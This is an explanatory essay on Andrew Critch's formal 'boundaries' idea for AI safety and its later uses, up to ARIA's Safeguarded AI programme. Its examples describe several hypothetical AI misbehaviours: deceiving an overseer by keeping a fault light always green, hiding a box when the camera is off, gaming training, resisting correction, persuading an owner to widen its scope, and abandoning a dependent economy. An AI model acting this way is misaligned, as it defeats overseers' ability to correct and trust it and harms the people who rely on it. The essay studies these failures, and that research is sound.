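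Checking the decision rule doesn't reveal the lie either. "Press stop when the light is red" describes the deceived overseer perfectly, so by the paramecium test the AI has respected the rule. One could detect the lie by measuring how much information the light gives about faults, which falls to zero bits when the light is always green. But somebody would still have to decide which facts the overseer is entitled to learn, since that can't be derived from mutual information.

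In a comment under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad gave a related account, in which you pierce a boundary if you make a model that treats it as intact predict worse than the best model that uses the same variables but lets influences cross. In Critch's terms, this is close to an increase in description error. Davidad says that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, because it travels by the usual route through the senses, but that a sound that causes damage does. Enclosing somebody's house in concrete while they are inside probably does too, since a model of a normal person predicts that they can walk to the next street.

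Advertising gets only a "maybe", which davidad calls "a weak point" of the concept. He wants additional criteria against psychological harm, including extreme persuasion. One option is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Another is to add a separate criterion for deception, but this would require modelling a person's mental states as beliefs about the world, which is much more than counting bits across a boundary. The second option still seems closer to what corrigibility needs, since an overseer who never hears from the AI can't learn much about whether to correct it.

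Some harms do not cross the victim's boundary. davidad concedes that destroying all of somebody's food sources almost surely does not pierce it, so he would add positive goals such as providing food and clean water. Another commenter under the same post imagined an attacker who hurts a man named Steve by creating minds that Steve would care about and making them suffer, without telling him. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary, but many people would say the attacker has wronged him.

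### Three loops and a broken abstraction

Critch describes machine learning as three nested loops. A trained system runs in the innermost loop, training adjusts that system in the middle loop, and people try out different specifications of what they want in the outermost loop. The *inner alignment problem* is that the running system can violate the intentions implicit in its training. The *outer alignment problem* is that training can violate the intentions of the people who specified it.

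To express these failures as boundary violations, Critch treats an abstraction as a kind of boundary. An abstraction, Abstr, turns a full world state w into a simpler state that leaves out most of the detail. T gives the probabilities of the next world state, and T' gives those of the next simplified state. The abstraction is accurate if

T'(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w)).

On the left you simplify first and then predict, while on the right you let the real world take its step and then simplify the result. Critch notes the similarity to JEPA, a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which a system learns to ignore details that are hard to predict.

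Suppose a warehouse manager tracks only the number of boxes on a shelf and predicts that each order will remove one. With 100 boxes and one order, the manager correctly predicts that 99 will remain. Now suppose a robot learns to hide an extra box whenever the camera is off. The next count then depends on the camera, which the manager's abstraction leaves out, so a prediction from the count alone will sometimes be wrong. Critch counts this influence of ignored details on the simplified state as a kind of boundary violation. It matters because people choose their actions using abstractions like the manager's, and can't steer towards the results they want once those abstractions stop working.

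This account explains well why a system that games its training is dangerous even before it does anything dramatic. But the equation alone is too easy to satisfy. An abstraction that gives every possible world the same label predicts perfectly, because the label never changes. A useful abstraction has to keep the details that matter to somebody, which brings back the preferences Critch wanted to keep out of the foundations.

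Breaking an abstraction isn't always wrong. A new vaccine invalidates a doctor's old predictions about who will fall ill, and nobody would call that a violation. Critch claims more broadly that optimizers tend to violate boundaries unless they specifically respect them, so each loop needs to respect the boundaries and abstractions of the others. This tendency is plausible, since useful resources often lie on the other side of a boundary. Getting the loops to respect each other is a goal for training, and he does not propose a method for reaching it.

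### The electrician's scope of work

Consequentialism judges actions by their results. An AI that reasons this way may resist correction and confinement, since both can stop it from getting the results it seeks. Critch proposes *scoped consequentialism*, in which an agent has a goal and a scope, and keeps both its reasoning and its actions within the scope as it pursues the goal. He places this between pure consequentialism and rule consequentialism, which picks rules for their good results and then judges actions by the rules.

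In Critch's example, an electrician who repairs your home isn't allowed to sneak in and unplug your heater, even if this would prevent an electrical fault. By default, you are the boundary between the electrician and your home. When you open that boundary for a repair, the repair becomes a boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. These boundaries are approximate, so you can laugh if the electrician overhears you talking to your mother about a television series and makes a joke.

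An electrician who rigs your broken thermostat to send your mother emails from your account violates a boundary, even though, as Critch points out, the electrician directly touches only electrical things. This is true even if the email asks her to bring wire cutters, because thermostats aren't supposed to send emails and electricians aren't supposed to use your account. The scope of a job therefore has to cover the routes by which the work affects other things, as well as the permitted objects or topics.

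Critch thinks it would be a mistake to build the scope into the goal as a penalty for stepping outside it. One reason may be that, in the electrician example, a large enough benefit would outweigh a finite penalty and justify the email. A scope can also restrict what an agent thinks about, so an electrician who reads your letters has exceeded it even if nothing else changes. This standard is demanding for an AI, because its developers would have to inspect its reasoning as well as its actions. If the scope includes asking the owner for permission, a goal-directed system has a reason to persuade the owner to widen it.

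### Twins with perfect boundaries

To ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, you have to choose which part of the world to change while everything else works as usual. Critch points out that his definition already picks out that part, the active boundary (A). This works well in ordinary cases. For example, to ask what would have happened if an electrician had cut the other wire, you change only the movement of the electrician's hand.

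In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are so alike that they will make the same choice, so changing one twin's action while holding the other's fixed gives a combination that can't happen. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, tells an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of the function that it and its twin both compute, which leads each twin to cooperate.

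Critch denies that a Markov blanket makes Twin 1 fully independent of her environment, which contains Twin 2. He says that for this decision she should treat her twin's insides and actions as part of the same organism as herself. He concludes that many decision problems, though probably not all, become more straightforward once you draw the boundaries correctly.

Critch's formulas don't support that restatement, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose both twins' viscera hold the same bit, "cooperate" or "defect" with equal probability, and each twin keeps the bit and acts on it at the next step. Twin 1's present viscera determine her next viscera and action, so observing Twin 2 adds nothing to a prediction of them, and infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is also zero, because the environment already contains Twin 2's copy of the bit, so Twin 1's viscera can't improve a prediction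 about the environment. Since both are zero, Twin 1 has a perfect boundary by Critch's standard.

His claim does hold for a blanket at a single moment. Before either twin acts, her present action and perception don't reveal the bit, but her twin does, so her viscera and her environment share 1 bit. The formulas in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* instead test whether the present environment helps predict her next state once we know her present one. By that test, a resemblance the twins have had since birth is not a leak. Intervening gives the same answer for the inward direction. If you altered Twin 2's mind and held Twin 1's present state fixed, Twin 1 would act as before.

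The formulas don't give a reason to merge the twins either. One boundary around both also has zero leakage, but so does a boundary around Twin 1 and any stranger with a perfect boundary. The reason to treat the twins as one organism is that they compute the same function, which infiltration and exfiltration don't measure.

Critch had come close to this difficulty two months earlier, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He wrote that an agent using functional decision theory draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function. He asked how two identical or nearly identical algorithms could recognise, or decide, that they are the same in the relevant sense. He answered briefly that they would still have to draw boundaries in an abstract space of algorithms, marking what counts as their inputs, outputs and internals. He gave no version of the leak formulas for that space, so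 a twin whose reasoning differs slightly from her sister's still can't use the formulas to decide whether she and her sister are one organism.

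## Finding boundaries in the world, and who has used the definition

Each of Critch's restatements assumes that someone has already drawn the boundary. This is fairly easy to do for a house or a confined AI, which stay in place, but harder for an animal that decides where to go. In November 2023 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot mark the edges of such an agent.

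### The grasshopper's next hop

Eisenstat starts from Pearl's kind of blanket, which is a set of nodes in a causal diagram of the world. The nodes represent the physical properties of each small region of space and time. If a grasshopper sits still or moves along a predictable path, you can pick out the nodes around it at every moment. But if it hops left or right depending on what it sees, the diagram covers both possibilities, and the blanket has to be the same set of nodes in both. A blanket that includes both landing places also encloses some empty air, and one that stops where the paths divide doesn't enclose the grasshopper after it hops. Almost everything we call an agent responds to its surroundings in this way, so it raises the same problem.

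You can't escape the problem by waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes. Demski points out that a blanket is a fact about a model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of its variables. Once you know all the values, no variable gives you any more information about another, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket. You could instead build the diagram with one node for "the grasshopper at this moment", wherever it is, but then you have put the grasshopper into the model by hand and don't need a blanket to find it.

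Critch's formulas can measure how much information leaks into and out of a fixed region. Suppose a world has two places and a grasshopper that carries one bit of memory, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A fair coin toss decides whether a light is on at each step, and the grasshopper hops to the other place whenever it is. V is the contents of the left-hand place, P is the light and E is the contents of the right-hand place. A quarter of the time, the grasshopper is on the right and the light is on, so its memory is about to enter V from E. Infiltration is therefore 0.25 bits per step, and so is exfiltration, because the grasshopper leaves as often as it arrives. If V is instead the grasshopper's memory, wherever the grasshopper is, and E is its location, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero.

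John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the general version of this point in reply to Demski. Eisenstat's argument applies to what Wentworth called "structural" blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut the diagram in two. But a blanket can be any random variable that, once known, makes one part of the world independent of another. The temperature of an animal's skin is a valid random variable, even though the skin's movement makes it complicated to compute from raw physics. Demski accepted this and added a note to his post saying the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

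Wentworth had expected more resistance, so he raised an objection himself. He argued that if we know which function of the variables is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is, so the simple account is missing something. Demski disagreed, since you can know that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He is right about the location of a particular grasshopper on a particular day. But anyone who can write down the function already has a method for picking the grasshopper out of a complete physical description of the world, and many people had hoped that blankets would provide that method.

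Demski was also still worried about causal direction. The arrows in a causal diagram show which way influence runs, and Critch needs that information to call A the system's actions and P its perceptions. If the blanket is an arbitrary random variable with no place in the diagram, it has no arrows. One commenter suggested building a coarser causal model on top of the detailed one and mapping between them so that interventions at the two levels match. "The grasshopper extends its legs" could then be a cause in its own right, regardless of where its atoms are or what they are doing. This seems like the right kind of fix, but it remained a sketch.

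Another commenter noted that Critch's definition already allows the boundary to move, because his maps are functions of the world state. Demski answered that Critch's construction isn't really a Markov blanket, since Critch cares about approximate information boundaries, and that Critch perhaps should not have called it one. Demski also asked how to define conditional independence for boundaries that depend on the state, and guessed that the answer would be equivalent to Wentworth's. The two-place world supports his guess, because its second map follows the grasshopper and the ordinary formulas apply unchanged to the resulting variables.

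That map is bijective, as Critch requires, only because every state of the two-place world contains exactly one grasshopper. With no grasshopper, there would be no memory for the map to output, and with two, there would be more than one candidate. Critch doesn't explain what his maps should do in such cases. This gap matters because the definition is supposed to describe survival, and in some possible world states the organism is dead and its parts are scattered.

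### One clock for the whole world

Critch's model also advances the whole world in steps on a single clock. Garrabrant objected to this in his comment on Part 3a. As far as he can tell, time is mostly about screening off: once the present is known, the past adds no information about the future. Boundaries are mostly about screening off too, so he thinks it is especially important to get time right here, and he would like to define boundaries without assuming time.

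In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad calls the global clock "clearly inadequate". He prefers a partial order of causal precedence, which puts some pairs of events in order and leaves the rest unordered. If two people exchange letters, each letter comes before its reply, but there may be no order between their breakfasts. Davidad thinks a partial order may be adequate for his purposes, but he considers Garrabrant's approach better still and would not be shocked if it proved crucially necessary. Garrabrant's approach draws on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Davidad adds that defining boundaries in that setting is even harder.

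The single clock is awkward even for simple models of conversation. A commenter on Part 3a connected two of Critch's systems so that each one's actions feed the other's perceptions. A reply then takes at least three steps, because the message has to travel from the first system's actions to the second's perceptions, then to the second's actions, and then back to the first's perceptions. But in many standard models, both agents act and perceive the result within a single step. Applying Critch's formulas to such a model requires dividing its steps more finely, and the measured leaks can depend heavily on how they are divided.

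### A program that looks for agents

Gunnar Zarncke's program, from December 2025, tries to find agents in data. Its input is a table of numbers recorded over time from simulated agents, with no labels showing which variables belong to which agent. The program first discards variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest into N clusters of variables that share a lot of mutual information, and tests each cluster for the blanket property. If the tests fail, it lowers N and tries again. Once they succeed, it classifies each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal and treats everything else as external.

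The test is whether a cluster's next internal state and the next external state are independent, given the cluster's present internal, sensory and active states. Zarncke allows a little mutual information, ε, to remain because every real boundary leaks and an agent with a perfect boundary could not learn or communicate. He lists Critch's sequence as related work, but takes the division into four kinds of variable from a 2018 paper by Friston and colleagues.

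This condition is weaker than Critch's. In the four-bit world where V copies E directly at every step and E is always a fresh coin toss, the next V equals the present E. That gives no information about the next E, so the cluster passes with 0 bits of mutual information, although Critch's infiltration is 1 bit. The test would also miss an interior that writes directly to the outside, because it conditions on the interior's present state. It does better when the environment changes only occasionally. If E flips one time in ten, the next V helps to predict the next E, and the mutual information is about 0.21 bits. Critch's infiltration is then 0.47 bits, so measuring his leaks requires his own formulas.

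Zarncke tried the program on simple state machines in a shared environment. When agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one. He thinks this makes sense because interacting agents are not independent and he had set ε as low as practical. It is still a serious limitation, since the agents that matter most for safety interact with people. The program also merged several solar panels that responded identically to sunlight into a single agent, and the blanket test confirmed the result. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. The merger was probably due more to the clustering than to the test, since each panel could pass the test alone if its own light reading already predicts what the other panels will do.

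The program doesn't solve the grasshopper problem. Zarncke suggests describing moving agents by properties that stay the same as they move, which is close to Wentworth's answer, and mentions machine-learning methods that might find such properties. He acknowledges that a hidden common cause can make the program draw boundaries in the wrong places, and that the computation required grows combinatorially with the number of variables. By his own account, the method does not yet discover agents in real-world data.

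### A rule for machines that need not love us

The most ambitious use of boundaries came from davidad, whose *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) proposed that people and AI systems together build a detailed mathematical model of the world that the people would understand. Stakeholders would state what they want, and what they want to rule out, in the language of that model. Before anyone carried out a plan, a formally verified checker would establish that it meets those requirements with high probability.

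The plan needs a requirement that people can write down. Davidad's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that there are some features of the world's future course, understandable to humans, that can all feasibly be kept near zero, and that keeping them there makes it very likely that humanity survives. "Deontic" here refers to rules about what one must not do. The reasoning, given in *Safety first*, is that safety only requires avoiding actively harmful outcomes, which is hopefully easier than giving an AI system all of our values.

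Davidad was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of Critch's and Garrabrant's work on boundaries. In *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, Chris Lakin quotes him as hoping for a property that is weaker than everything humanity would endorse on ideal reflection but stronger than "Don't Kill Everyone". His candidate is respect for boundaries, which deliberately leaves a lot out. According to an explanation of the plan quoted in the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside a person's Markov blanket.

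Boundaries appeal to davidad because they don't require an AI system to care about people. He doubts that humans could be full parties to a bargain over values between superintelligences, so he would keep superintelligent systems confined and take from them only plans for limited tasks that verifiably leave people's natural boundaries intact. In his dialogue with Lakin, he suggests a more speculative use, which he says he hasn't thought much about. Even if an AI system understood a person well enough to model them as a predictable mechanism, a boundary could still identify that person as a player in a cooperative game.

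A commenter on Lakin's compilation described how an AI system could obey the rule and still kill everyone. The system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run civilisation by themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. It crosses nobody's boundary, but people die because they can't support themselves. Lakin replied that if the system had promised support under an agreement, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. This reply covers only an AI system that made a promise, and Critch's formulas have no term for promises.

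Critch's idea of a niche looks more useful here because a niche depends on a hospitable environment, but it doesn't ensure that people have food. A situation rule under which machines keep delivering food would stop fitting once the machines stopped. Another situation rule could describe the famine equally well, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the first. To ensure that people eat, you have to require the supply of food directly, as davidad does when he adds positive goals to his rule.

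The same commenter thought that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right even though it violated a boundary. Lakin wondered whether the theory should then minimise the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Minimising violations would also undo much of what davidad wants from the rule. A system that may commit one violation to prevent two has to weigh consequences across the whole world, and a powerful system that weighs them badly could do great harm.

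Lakin had by then become the main populariser of the idea. In 2023 he published an introduction to the mathematics of Part 3a. It drops the split between A and P and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. He suggests that exfiltration is more like a loss of privacy, which perhaps only the person concerned can prevent. His version is easier to learn than Critch's, but it loses the distinction between crossing and violating, and it still doesn't rule out deception. A commenter argued that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can only get in through the official channels. The commenter thought the only responsible course against a superintelligent environment might be to take no input for a very long time.

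### From viscera to category theory

Critch kept using the idea after Part 3a. The compilation quotes his March 2023 essay on values shared between distant civilisations, where he warns that he does not use "boundary" to mean just any constraint or social norm. In February 2024 he attended a three-day Conceptual Boundaries Workshop. Lakin lists thirteen participants, including davidad, Garrabrant and Demski, and reports a $40,000 grant from the blogger Scott Alexander for further projects and workshops.

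A Mathematical Boundaries Workshop followed in April 2024 to develop the mathematics for eventual real-world use. Few people came to both events, and davidad could not attend the second. Evan Miyazono, one of the organisers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had invited more people with a strong mathematical background, many of whom turned out to be category theorists. Category theory studies mathematical structures through the maps between them and is useful for describing how parts combine into larger systems.

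On the second day, Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on the *good regulator theorem* from control theory, often summed up as "every good controller of a system must be a model of that system". The participants liked the talk so much that they devoted most of the remaining work to related ideas. One group tried to generalise the *law of requisite variety*, under which a controller needs a wide enough range of responses to counter the disturbances it faces. These results concern how a system keeps itself within safe limits, so they are more relevant to clause (d) of Critch's definition than to his leak formulas.

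Another group wrote down every key word and symbol in Virgo's talk. According to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, written by a participant, Virgo had been thinking of the symbols as sets and ordinary functions, while others were silently translating them into different branches of category theory. The participant had come to negotiate the meaning of "boundary" and "boundary violation", but found the group negotiating the meaning of "system" and "dynamics" instead.

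As a remedy, the group proposed adopting the *double categorical systems theory* of the mathematician David Jaz Myers. In this theory, every system has an interface, and systems interact by connecting their interfaces to form a larger system with its own interface. This suits cells that form a body or people who form a company, which Critch's single division into V, A, P and E handles poorly. But the group still had to define the state space, time and what counts as part of a system before the theory could express Critch's definition, which begins with those three things.

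Miyazono wanted to be able to specify a boundary violation in one scientific model and reliably recognise the same violation in another, which would have suited davidad's plan for a large stock of connected models. He warned that pursuing this could "significantly diverge" from Critch's formulation. He also noted that participants had been using "boundary" to mean both the edge of an agent's body and the edge of the range of conditions in which the agent can stay alive. He thought the second might be better called a margin.

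### What Britain's programme funded

Davidad's plan became a government programme at ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research. Lakin put its budget at more than $74 million over four years. Davidad now describes his 2022 draft as largely outdated by the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). *Safeguarded AI* keeps the world model, the formal specification and the checker, but does not mention Critch or the boundaries of agents.

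The thesis uses a placeholder called "Harmed" where it might have used a definition of boundary violation. Its example specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. The experts who build each model would have to define harm for their own application. A measure of infiltration could in principle fill the placeholder, but the applications in the thesis, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, have more obvious definitions of failure.

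The specification also has trouble with the abandoned economy. A system that stops maintaining the machines is doing nothing, which is also what it does in the comparison case. The same people die in both cases, so the formula counts no harm. The result changes if the comparison starts before people became dependent on the system, but the example does not determine which starting point to use.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, davidad has since become technical adviser. His successor as programme director, Nora Ammann, published a new thesis in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely. The programme therefore moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for mathematical verification, and chose cybersecurity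 as the first application. The new thesis doesn't mention Critch or the boundaries of agents either.

The programme has kept more of the second workshop's mathematics than of Critch's. Both theses cite Myers, and the newer one proposes category theory as the common foundation for its models. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists a theory project on profunctors, a tool from category theory. Lakin was still recommending boundaries in July 2025. When Eric Neyman proposed a "night-watchman" superintelligence as a first step towards a good future, Lakin commented with a link to his dialogue with davidad. Davidad had earlier suggested that such a watchman might only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors.
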